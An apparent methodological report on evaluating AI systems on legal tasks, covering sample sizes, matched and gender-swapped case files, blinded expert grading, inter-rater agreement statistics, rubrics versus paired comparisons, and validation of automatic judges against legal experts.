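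*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, but relies on the normal distribution only above about 100 questions. A set of 40 tasks is below that threshold, so the margins here use the *t*-distribution, which allows for small samples. The 95% margin is about 4.3 points either side of the measured difference with matched tasks and 6.7 with unmatched ones.

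The correlation of 0.6 may be too high. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared multiple-choice questions. The standard error of the difference between two models was about 1.3 points with pairing and 1.6 without it, which implies a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. At a correlation of 0.35, the standard error in the 40-task example would be 2.7 points. Of the 15 pairwise comparisons among the six models, five looked statistically significant, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

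Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a test needs. Under the assumptions of the example, 40 tasks per type would detect a true difference of about six points 80% of the time. Detecting a three-point difference would take nearly 160 tasks per type. Pass-or-fail scoring needs far more tasks because its scores vary more. Near a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation is 50 points, so 40 matched tasks would leave a standard error of about 7 points.

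Existing legal tests are often no larger than the example. The figures in *PLawBench* imply about 26 consultation tasks and 39 document-drafting tasks, with an average of more than 20 scoring criteria per task. Adding criteria makes the score for each task more detailed, but it doesn't increase the number of cases. Forty tasks per type, or 200 in all, is a reasonable minimum for finding large differences between systems, but too few to rank close competitors.

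### One file for all five task types

Suppose a model scores 80 on drafting and 60 on precedent search. If the drafting tasks came from deposit disputes and the search tasks from contested mergers, the gap might exist only because mergers are harder. Using one case file for all five requests rules out this explanation. Each request should run in a separate session, because a model that has just searched for precedents could use them in the letter.

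Even with shared files, the scores for two task types are not on a common scale. A strict scoring sheet for precedent search could produce the 20-point gap by itself. It is safer to compare systems within each task type and then check whether the gap between them changes across types. If one system leads by 15 points on drafting and trails by 5 on precedent search, case difficulty and strict scoring are unlikely to explain the reversal.

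When five tasks share a case file, their scores are not independent, because a system that misunderstands the lease may do badly on all five. Miller corrects for this by treating tasks from the same source as a cluster, and found that on one reading test the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. If scores within a file have a correlation of 0.3, then 200 tasks from 40 files give about as precise an overall average as 91 independent tasks. Few real cases suit all five task types, because the file must include both a document worth reviewing and a question on which courts have divided. An evaluator may therefore need additional files that serve only one type.

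### Two files that differ in one feature

An evaluator can also write two versions of a file that differ in one feature, such as a party's gender, and see whether the answers change. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) did this with an invented Czech divorce in *Gender Bias in LLMs*. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers then added one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence, to one parent's side of the story. They asked four models how the parents should divide the children's time, and ran each combination 20 times.

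The useful comparisons are Eve with Parent2 and Adam with Parent1, because Adam and Eve differ in more than gender. Eve earns less and took the parental leave. The table shows the average percentage of the children's time that each model gave to a parent who had repeatedly harmed the other parent.

| Model | Eve | Parent2 | Adam | Parent1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.89 | 30.00 | 27.25 | 29.21 |
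| GPT-5 nano | 22.22 | 5.26 | 1.94 | 14.71 |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.11 | 39.50 | 35.26 | 33.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.12 | 23.12 | 23.33 | 22.78 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, naming the violent parent Eve raised that parent's share by almost 38 points, while naming the violent parent Adam lowered it by 2. The names had little effect on the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. GPT-5 nano favored Eve and penalized Adam, but its answers varied widely from run to run.

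The case of a parent who moves the children to Prague without consent shows why the neutral version matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Eve 70% of the time and Adam 29%, a gap of 41 points. In the neutral version, it gave Parent2 65% and Parent1 34%, a gap of 31 points, so the names account for only about 10 points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because a model may infer from the parental leave that Parent2 is the mother. A third version, in which Adam earns less and took the leave, would separate the effect of the name from that of the role.

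Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and report no significance tests. All the runs concern one family, so they can't show how the models would treat other divorces. The large effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 might also be partly a recording error. If the model sometimes put Adam's share first, software that took the first number as Eve's would record her 30% share as 70%. This is only a guess, but it is hard to rule out because the researchers generally kept the extracted ratio and not the full answer.

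Pairs like these work only if the changed feature should make no legal difference. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one fact at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments to produce 177,100 versions. They excluded crimes for which the changed fact matters in law, as a defendant's occupation does in a bribery case. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of emergency-room triage, similarly makes no gender-swapped pairs for pregnancy-related and other sex-linked conditions. It changes gender and name separately because a new first name can also suggest a different ethnic background.

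Models can answer differently even when the file stays the same, so a changed answer doesn't prove bias. On average, changing a fact altered the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments that Hu, Xue and colleagues tested. To find bias, they looked for shifts in a consistent direction, and in 14 of 15 models they found more of these than chance would explain. When a defendant's gender had a significant effect, women generally received shorter sentences. Running the unchanged file several times would show how much variation to expect from chance alone.

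Some changes to a case should change the model's answer. If the landlord in the deposit dispute had sent the list after 29 days instead of 41, a model that still called it late would not be applying the statute. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a related test that keeps the facts of a case the same but changes the legal authority the model must apply. Two authorities can lead to the same result, so an unchanged verdict may be correct. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the correct verdicts differ.

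Some studies of gender in legal text don't use matched files. In *Navigating the AI legal landscape*, Blasi Casagran, Ballesta Martí and colleagues (2026) gave eight Spanish drafting requests to ClickUp, a commercial tool, and found masculine forms such as *trabajador* (worker) in seven of the documents. This is evidence only about wording, and the masculine is also the generic form in Spanish. Because there was no second version of each request, the study can't show whether a woman would get a worse employment contract than a man. In a matched test, researchers would request the same contract for a woman and for a man and compare the pay and terms.

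### Clarifying and revising

These tests all consist of one request and one answer, but in practice lawyers ask questions, clients remember things late, and drafts go back for changes. Shao and colleagues object that most legal tests give the model a finished set of facts, so they don't test whether it can establish them. In their design, one model plays a client who has the clinic record but discloses facts only when asked. A second model asks the questions, and a third writes up the facts for comparison with the record.

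This design keeps the case file fixed but lets the conversation vary. Two systems may therefore receive different facts from the same file, which reduces control but is fair if asking good questions is part of the task. A more serious weakness is that Shao and colleagues used the same model as client, questioner and writer in each run, so a high score could come from a talkative client rather than good questions. An evaluator comparing systems should use the same simulated client for all of them.

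Revision is harder to standardize. The evaluator can write a second message in advance, such as "The landlord has now returned $300; please update the letter", and send it to every system. This works for new facts, but criticism written in advance may not fit a particular system's draft. A lawyer could respond to each draft, but the result would then depend partly on the lawyer. Fixed single-turn tasks therefore remain the better basis for comparing first answers, but they can't show which system would produce the best letter after three rounds of comments, which might be one with a weak first draft.

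## Blinded expert assessors

A blinded assessor is an expert who judges answers to the same set of tasks without knowing which system or person wrote each one. Removing the author's name isn't enough, because the assessor also shouldn't know whether the author is human, what result the researchers expect, or how other assessors scored the answer.

Blinding assessors to other people's scores matters because graders drift toward a grade they have already seen, according to research cited in *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers. German constitutional law does not forbid letting a second examiner see the first examiner's grade, but if the two then agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the grade is right.

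Knowing the hypothesis can have a similar effect. An assessor who has heard that a company hopes to beat human lawyers may look harder for faults or merits in its answers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a study of literary writing, researchers never told the judges whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and no expert judged their own work. The second precaution matters in law too, because a specialist who wrote one of the human answers will recognize it.

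### How a label changes the rating

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, tested the effect of a label directly. They gave 75 lawyers and law students in Czechia two one-page documents in which a debtor acknowledges unpaid rent. People had written both documents, but each participant saw one labeled as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted. The labels were swapped for about half of the participants. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

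| Rating | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all participants | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Correctness, lawyers | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| Correctness, students | 4.81 | 4.19 |
| Language, all participants | 4.55 | 3.97 |
| Language, lawyers | 4.33 | 3.88 |
| Language, students | 4.71 | 4.05 |

The overall differences are statistically significant. Students seemed more sensitive to the label than lawyers did, but that difference could be due to chance. The complaints were about structure, wording and missing detail, which are more a matter of taste than legal requirements are. Nobody complained that either document failed to meet those requirements.

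The experiment probably exaggerates the bias that arises when an assessor only suspects that AI wrote a text, because its labels were highlighted at the top and bottom of each page and repeated in the questions. Still, *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found a similar bias in judgments of literary style. Labels shifted human judgments by 13.7 percentage points in favor of texts labeled as human-written, and AI models' judgments by 34.3 points. Evaluators who use an automatic judge therefore need to hide the author from it as well.

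Naming the source of advice can also hide a preference. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked 100 members of the British public how confident they would be acting on short pieces of legal advice written by lawyers or GPT-4o. When the source was hidden, participants rated their confidence at 7.23 out of 9 for the model's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. When the source was shown, the ratings were 7.42 and 7.30, too close to show a preference. Another 78 participants who did not know the source also preferred the model's advice (7.08 to 6.82).

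### Whether readers can tell anyway

Hiding the label does little good if assessors can tell from the text who wrote it. In a third experiment, Schneiders and colleagues asked 110 people to rate how likely it was that a lawyer or a model had written each text. The ratings scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means roughly that, given one text by a lawyer and one by the model, a participant would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time.

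Experts' judgments vary more. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for practicing depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Three attorneys compared real testimony with simulated answers to the same questions and chose the more plausible. A law firm associate chose the simulated testimony 15 times out of 50 and the real testimony 10 times, and otherwise called a tie or rejected both. A senior litigator was almost evenly split, at 16 to 14. The third attorney, who had an engineering background and had worked on deposition simulators, chose the real testimony 45 times out of 50 and called the other five ties.

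The question was about plausibility, so the first two attorneys may have had suspicions they did not act on. But the third attorney's result suggests that people who read a lot of AI text, as many lawyers now do, are harder to blind.

Studies outside law also give mixed results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who recognized 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers did better with research proposals, correctly identifying 79% of the AI-written ones and 72% of the human ones. Two AI reviewers classified every proposal correctly. Evaluators should therefore expect blinding to be partial and should measure how well it worked.

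*Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, an Indian study of the exam for Supreme Court advocates, shows several ways blinding can fail. Some answers opened with phrases such as "In my capacity as a legal AI...", although the prompts forbade this, and graders often wrote that they suspected AI. Each grader also received three pairs of scripts per exam paper, all containing the same human script. Four of the five graders gave it an identical mark each time, so they had probably recognized it or marked it only once. A grader who noticed the repeated script could easily guess that the other three came from models. The researchers say they randomized the order within pairs, but their description of the grading packet lists the AI script as A and the human script as B.

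### Preparing and assigning the answers

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Someone who will not judge the answers removes names, product marks and phrases that reveal the author, and keeps the originals. Schneiders and colleagues cut the lawyers' restatements of the facts, and for the third experiment also cut openings such as "As a lawyer" from three of the model's answers. Legal experts checked that the cuts to the lawyers' advice had not changed its meaning.
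2. The same person gives all the answers the same file type, typeface and margins. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), researchers had a model take the citation exams that student-run law reviews use to choose editors, and transcribed its answers into the layout the human applicants used. The law reviews could then grade the model alongside the applicants, without knowing which one it was, wherever this was practical.
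3. Software randomizes the order of the tasks, and of the answers within each task, separately for each assessor.
4. Some answers go to two or more assessors, who work independently. Without this overlap, nobody can measure agreement.
5. After submitting all their scores, the assessors guess who wrote each answer, say how sure they are, and note what gave it away.

Asking assessors to guess who wrote each answer before they finish scoring would make them think about authorship while they score. Even guesses collected at the end can be hard to interpret. Assessors who give high scores to answers they believe a person wrote may be biased, or they may assume that good answers come from people. Researchers can check whether the ranking of the systems stays the same among assessors who guessed no better than chance.

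### When format is part of the quality

Standardizing the layout is harmless when the layout doesn't matter to the user, but in drafting and document review it often does. Suppose a model begins its answer to the tenant with "Here is your letter" and ends by offering to make it firmer. A careful evaluator would want to delete both remarks because they suggest that a chatbot wrote the answer. But the tenant would also have to delete them before sending the letter, so removing them hides a defect that the assessor was supposed to find.

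Blinding is harder for document review, where the lawyer wants a table that ties each issue to a clause. Leaving the tables in may reveal which answers came from models, but converting every answer to plain paragraphs would hide whether a system had produced a table.

Length can also mislead assessors about who wrote a text. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), readers tended to assume longer texts were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. But in the study by Schneiders and colleagues, the lawyers wrote more than the model, averaging 170 words to its 124. The researchers chose not to equalize the lengths because a word limit would have distorted the advice that people actually get. That choice seems right for legal tasks, where knowing how much to write is part of the skill.

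A reasonable rule is to remove a feature only if the user would not care about it. Logos and typefaces can go, but headings, tables and stray remarks should stay. For drafting and review, the evaluator can use two panels. One reads a plain-text version and judges the legal content, and the other reads the original and judges whether it is ready to use. The second panel will be harder to blind, so its guesses about authorship matter more. Using two panels costs more, and conversion to plain text may lose some content, such as the link between a clause and a criticism of it.

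### Who counts as an expert

The right assessor depends on the type of task, because not every lawyer is qualified to judge every legal answer. For drafting, the assessor should be a lawyer who sends or files that kind of document in the relevant jurisdiction. The Indian study used certified advocates, who know what the court's registry will reject. For document review of leases, a lawyer who has litigated or negotiated them will have a better idea of which clauses cause trouble.

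Both lawyers and lay readers should assess explanations. Lawyers can judge whether an explanation states the law correctly, but they are poor judges of whether a tenant would understand it. Law professors, who judged the answers in the comparison described by Stanford University (2026), at least have experience of what confuses students. Lay readers can report what they understood, but they shouldn't grade correctness. Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so their participants may have preferred advice that was wrong.

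Much of the work of assessing precedent search is checking, and not all of it needs a specialist. A trained law graduate with a database can establish that a case exists and that a quotation is accurate, but judging whether the holding supports the point takes someone who practices in the field. Case-law mapping demands the most of assessors, because those who don't already know the area can't tell which line of cases is missing. If the courts are divided, it helps to have assessors who favor different sides.

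Assessors should have no stake in the result, which rules out employees of a company whose product is in the test. The evaluator should ask assessors how often they use language models and report the results separately for heavy users, because one attorney easily recognized the real testimony.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors compare the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 75. Each picks the first answer about 60% of the time. If they had both chosen at random at that rate, they would both have picked the first answer in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and the second in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would have agreed on 52% of pairs.

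Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$, the formula is:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.48$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance. These assessors' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Real figures for legal experts are often similar. Nagl reports a kappa of 0.64 for attorneys applying yes-or-no criteria in Legal Research Bench. For three experts scoring LEXam answers, Nagl reports 0.49 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses.

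Kappa can be misleading when one verdict is rare. If two assessors check for disqualifying errors and each passes 90% of the answers, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the answers by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. It is best to report raw agreement and kappa together.

For numerical scores, researchers usually report reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. A standard formula, Spearman-Brown, connects the two figures. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has

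$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If a single grader's scores have a reliability of 0.58, averaging the scores of two graders raises it to 0.73, three to 0.81 and five to 0.87. Three graders are therefore a sensible number when each answer's score matters, as in a reference set for testing an automatic judge.

Errors on individual answers matter less when comparing two systems, because they partly cancel out. Suppose the true gap between the systems varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one assessor's error in judging the gap is also 10 points. With money for 120 judgments, three assessors on each of 40 tasks would give a standard error of 1.8 points, and one assessor on each of 120 tasks would give 1.3. Adding tasks is therefore better than adding assessors per task, provided that more tasks are available, several assessors share the work, and each assessor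 judges both systems' answers to a task. A second assessor on perhaps a quarter of the tasks would then be enough to estimate agreement.

Some assessors can mark much more strictly than others and still agree with them on which answer is better. In the Indian study, the five graders gave the human script on court practice and procedure between 69 and 98 marks, but all five put the human candidate ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the three papers, by 9 to 50 marks out of 300. The evidence that the human did better is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much better, although the faulty blinding weakens both.

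### What a single grader leaves unknown

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had only one expert grade each answer in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. They took 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, three in each of seven subjects, and had three models answer each question under three prompts, which produced 189 answers. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty each graded the 27 answers in one subject.

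The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and no answer was rated excellent. In the real exam, a score below 25 is an instant failure. The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now well behind the best systems, so the scores are weak evidence of current performance.

The answers averaged about 9 points in civil law and 37 in constitutional law. The models may have known less civil law, or the civil law expert may have been stricter. The data can't separate these explanations because a different expert graded each subject. For the same reason, seven other experts could easily have put the overall average on the other side of 25. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify the variation between graders, and warn against comparing the scores with those of human candidates.

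Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because one expert marked every answer in a subject, so a strict grader lowered all the models' scores. When the prompt included sample answers and the relevant statutes, Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4o in all seven subjects, which is hard to attribute to one person's taste. Smaller differences are less reliable. Experts criticized the format, such as answers written in bullet fragments, in 10 of the 36 answers they commented on for the plainest prompt, but in only 4 of 68 when the prompt contained sample answers. An expert who cared less about format might have found a smaller benefit from the sample answers.

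The check for invented law also relied on one person, a law school graduate who examined 3,016 mentions of statutes and precedents. The graduate marked 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the statutes as false. A single annotator is less of a problem here because anyone can look up a citation and check the verdict. For the essays, a second expert could have re-marked six answers in each subject, which would have added only 42 gradings and given at least a rough estimate of agreement.

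### Error or open law

A low kappa can result from vague instructions as well as from assessors' mistakes, such as overlooking that the landlord sent the list after 41 days. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners graded bar exam essays under an official regulation that tells them to consider the final answer and the reasons together but leaves much of the calibration to their experience. Nagl reports that their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.36 overall and 0.75 where the regulation was explicit. Clearer instructions would probably have removed some of the disagreement.

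Competent lawyers can also disagree because the law is unsettled. Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weak argument can still earn fewer points. Evaluators could adopt the same rule for language models.

Once the independent scores are final, evaluators can show the assessors each other's reasons to find out whether they disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the point is open to dispute. An assessor who missed a date will usually concede. If both keep their positions and can cite authority for them, the evaluator should record the point as contested rather than take a majority vote or an average, since averaging scores of 85 and 40, for example, gives a score that neither assessor believes is right.

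How assessors should treat the contested point then depends on the type of task. An assessor who rejects the tenant's view of late lists shouldn't mark down a letter for relying on it. A survey of the case law should lose marks if it leaves out the opposing view, even when the assessor agrees with the tenant.

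## Rubrics, paired comparisons and automatic judges

A blinded assessor can judge two letters to the tenant's landlord in two ways. With a rubric, a written list of criteria with points, the assessor scores each letter on its own. In a paired comparison, the assessor reads both letters and picks the better one. Only the rubric shows where a letter lost points. The two methods can also rank the same answers differently.

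### Writing criteria and setting penalties

A short rubric for the tenant's letter could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Demands the full $1,800 | +8 |
| States that the list came after 41 days, when the statute allows 30 | +8 |
| Argues that faded paint is ordinary wear | +6 |
| Sets a date for payment | +4 |
| Needs no editing before the tenant signs | +4 |
| Concedes that the tenant stained the carpet | −6 |
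| Demands a penalty that the statute does not contain | Fails the letter |

Suppose one letter meets all five positive criteria, for 30 points, but also demands the nonexistent penalty. A plainer letter gives only the correct amount and dates, and earns 16. The penalty demand is a disqualifying error, which fails an answer whatever its other merits, so the plainer letter ranks higher. This is the right result because the tenant could safely send the plainer letter. If the rubric only deducted 10 points for the demand, the first letter would win by 20 to 16.

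An average score can hide such failures. One system might score 72 out of 100 on every letter, while another scores 80 on nine letters in ten and zero on the tenth, which is disqualified. Both average 72. A tenant who can't check the law should prefer the first system, so evaluators should report the share of disqualified answers separately.

The rules that legal experts followed in writing the criteria for *LexRubric* would suit most legal rubrics. Each criterion tests one requirement, allows only a yes or a no, and makes sense without the other criteria or outside material. Each carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. If $p_j$ is the value of criterion *j*, and $m_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

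$$R = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,m_j}{\sum_j \max(p_j, 0)}$$

The bottom line counts only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a very bad one can fall below 0.

The experts also tried to keep criteria from overlapping, which is hard when a rubric has both rewards and penalties. In one exam question, a courier leaves a package at the wrong door, and the man who lives there mistakes it for his own and later refuses to return it. An answer earns 7 points for rejecting the view that he committed fraud and loses 5 for calling the refusal fraud, so one wrong conclusion can make a 12-point difference. The experts may have wanted this, but rubric writers should check for such pairs.

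An example from *PLawBench* shows how detailed criteria can change a score. The case involved a couple who had divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home and later disputed some lottery winnings. One answer received 76.5 points out of 80 from a judge without a rubric, but 49 with the rubric. Under the rubric, it earned full marks for its conclusion but lost 15 of the 20 points for statutes and half the points for facts. The researchers chose this example to make their case, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

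### Criteria for each task or common dimensions

*PLawBench* scores each of its three tasks differently. In consultations, the model questions a client and earns 3 points for asking about a decisive fact, such as whether the client signed the loan contract, and 1 point for asking about a detail. In case analysis, it earns 10 points for a step of reasoning and 5 for a correctly cited statute. Steps that depend on each other earn points only in the right order. In a dispute over a copied image, for instance, the model must establish that copyright protects the image before it discusses infringement. In the third task, drafting legal documents, complaints and statements of defense have separate criteria, because a plaintiff must choose the right court and a defendant may want to object to it.

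The penalties also differ. A model that suggests backdating a contract during a consultation loses every point. In a court document, each wrong citation of a legal provision costs 10 points, so a complaint that relies on a repealed statute can lose only those 10. Failing the whole document would often be more sensible if someone is going to file it.

*LexRubric* also has separate criteria for each question, but groups them into six common dimensions: legal accuracy, reasoning, completeness, clarity, compliance with the task, and ethics and safety. Evaluators can therefore track one weakness across different tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 86.0% for clarity but only 37.8% for legal accuracy. A tenant who saw only its overall score of 56.4% would not know that its answers were clear but often wrong about the law.

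Scoring every task on the same dimensions works badly when a task has few criteria for one of them. Only 11 of LexRubric's 1,736 criteria for exam questions concern ethics and safety, so an exam score for that dimension would mean very little. Task-specific scoring avoids this problem, but its totals are hard to combine. PLawBench weights consultation, case analysis and drafting at 20%, 50% and 30%. It attributes these weights to the number of questions in each task, yet nearly nine in ten questions are case analysis. For a reader choosing a system for drafting, the drafting score is a better guide than the combined score.

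LexRubric also criticizes PLawBench for putting several requirements into one item. In one 5-point item, the answer must conclude that a company owes a debt, and loses 2 points if it omits the amount and 2 if it omits the interest. Splitting this item into three criteria would make each one easier to check, but separate yes-or-no criteria can miss how the parts of an argument fit together. PLawBench tries to capture this with a rule about the order of steps, though the rule gives no points to a sound analysis in a different order, even if a lawyer would accept it.

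For an evaluation by type of task, the best compromise is probably to write separate criteria for each task type, with each criterion testing one requirement and labeled with a dimension that all task types share. The evaluator can then compare systems within a task type and still see whether a system's errors are mainly legal or stylistic.

LexRubric checked its questions by running three Qwen3 models of different sizes on each one and flagging those on which a larger model failed to outscore a smaller one. Experts approved repairs to the criteria, and the researchers dropped questions that still separated the models poorly. The set shrank from 872 questions to 649. Tuning a rubric this way removes vague criteria, but it assumes that larger models give better answers, so it could also remove questions on which a smaller model really was better.

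### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

The usual summary of paired comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, with ties counting as half a win. A win rate depends on the opponents, so winning 70% of comparisons against weak systems may be less impressive than winning 55% against strong ones.

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each system *i* a strength $\theta_i$ and assuming that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

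$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Dividing this by the chance that *j* wins gives the odds, $e^{\theta_i - \theta_j}$, which depend only on the gap between the two strengths. If a system has a 75% chance of winning, its odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If system A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by the same amount, A leads C by 2.2. The odds of A beating C are then 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, a 90% chance.

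Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It can rank systems that no assessor compared directly if a chain of comparisons connects them. The statistical model assumes that quality lies on a single scale, so no set of strengths can reproduce circular preferences. For example, lawyers might prefer A to B for its depth, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity. The strengths are also relative, so a system could beat all its rivals at writing demand letters even if none of its letters were fit to send.

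### Which method recovered the intended order

The most direct evidence on the two methods comes from *JudgmentBench*, a study by researchers at Stanford University, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI. A fair test needs a standard of quality independent of both methods, so the researchers built one into the answers.

The study used 30 of the 100 tasks in Harvey's BigLaw Bench, chosen to balance practice area, type of task and apparent difficulty. The tasks included revising an indemnification clause in the client's favor and answering the arguments in a summary judgment brief. Each task came with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts had written and others had reviewed.

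Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Each prompt asked for an answer that was excellent, good or intermediate on all six of these qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers per task at each level, or 4,500 in total. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic for the work of law firm associates. The differences were also fairly subtle, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. The researchers had rejected ways of producing starker differences because these might have made the comparisons too easy.

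Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs, alternating between the two methods from task to task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Paired comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
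| Share of pairs in which the higher-level answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, by task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The researchers pooled the judgments from the paired comparisons by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each task, with the three answer levels as competitors. The rank correlation would be 1 if, on every task, the pooled judgments reproduced the intended order, and −1 if they reversed it. Guessing would put the higher-level answer ahead in 50% of pairs.

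The correlation is high despite the modest win rate because each pair of levels was compared about 17 times on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. The correlation of 0.91 therefore reflects the combined judgment of a large panel, and a single lawyer comparing two answers would still disagree with the intended order about a third of the time.

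Pooling helps rubric scores only if the criteria measure what differs between the levels, and these criteria mostly did not. On about three-quarters of them, answers from different levels earned the same points. The totals did not cluster near the maximum, so easy criteria alone don't explain the ties. Removing the penalties changed the lawyers' results very little. These rubrics were poor at detecting the differences between levels, but better rubrics might have detected more.

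The comparisons confound quality with length. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the lower-level answer with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

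The researchers split the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a remainder *Q*. If reversing the lengths only reverses the sign of *L*, then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. If the answers were equally long, the excellent ones would win about 57% of the time, which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the rubric scores were not corrected for length. The estimate is rough, and the share of the advantage that remains after removing length ranges from 6% to 57%. Some of the extra length was probably useful analysis, and the replacement answers may have been better or worse for reasons other than length.

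Surprisingly, lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, but those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The seven most senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or may have used a different standard for an excellent answer from the model's. Either explanation is a reason to be careful about treating the intended order as correct.

Paired comparison was faster and more sensitive, and it probably detected some real quality that the rubrics missed. But the gap between 0.91 and 0.15 overstates its advantage. Evaluators who use paired comparisons should check how often the longer answer wins and repeat some comparisons with the lengths reversed.

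### Testing an automatic judge against experts

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent 242 hours on 30 tasks, time the researchers value at about $48,500. An automatic judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person, costs far less. Before relying on one, an evaluator needs to have experts and the judge assess the same answers, and check whether the judge agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

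*PLawBench* tested three candidate judges in this way. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the average score given by three legal experts.

| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

As a judge, GPT-5.1 did well on case analysis and badly on consultation, while Qwen3-Max was weakest on case analysis. Evaluators should therefore validate a judge separately for each task type. The drafting figures come from only 20 documents, so the true correlation for Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the judge the researchers chose, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.88. The researchers also gave the model strange instructions for judging drafts, telling it to write a legal document and asking it to score one only at the end.

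The experts' own scores correlated with the group average at between 0.84 and 0.88, but these figures overstate how well the experts agreed, because each expert's score was part of that average. Even three people scoring at random would show a correlation of about 0.58 with their average. If every pair of experts agreed equally well, figures of 0.84 to 0.88 would imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 between any two of them. That is respectable for legal work, but the average still hides a lot of disagreement.

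For *LexRubric*, three experts and the automatic judge, Qwen3.6-27B, checked six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of criteria (kappa 0.59) and put 90% of model pairs in the same order as the experts did. When other automatic judges ranked all 18 models in the benchmark, they agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on about 99% of pairs. Part of the gap between 90% and 99% arises because the larger group included some very weak models that any judge would put last. Still, automatic judges can make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right.

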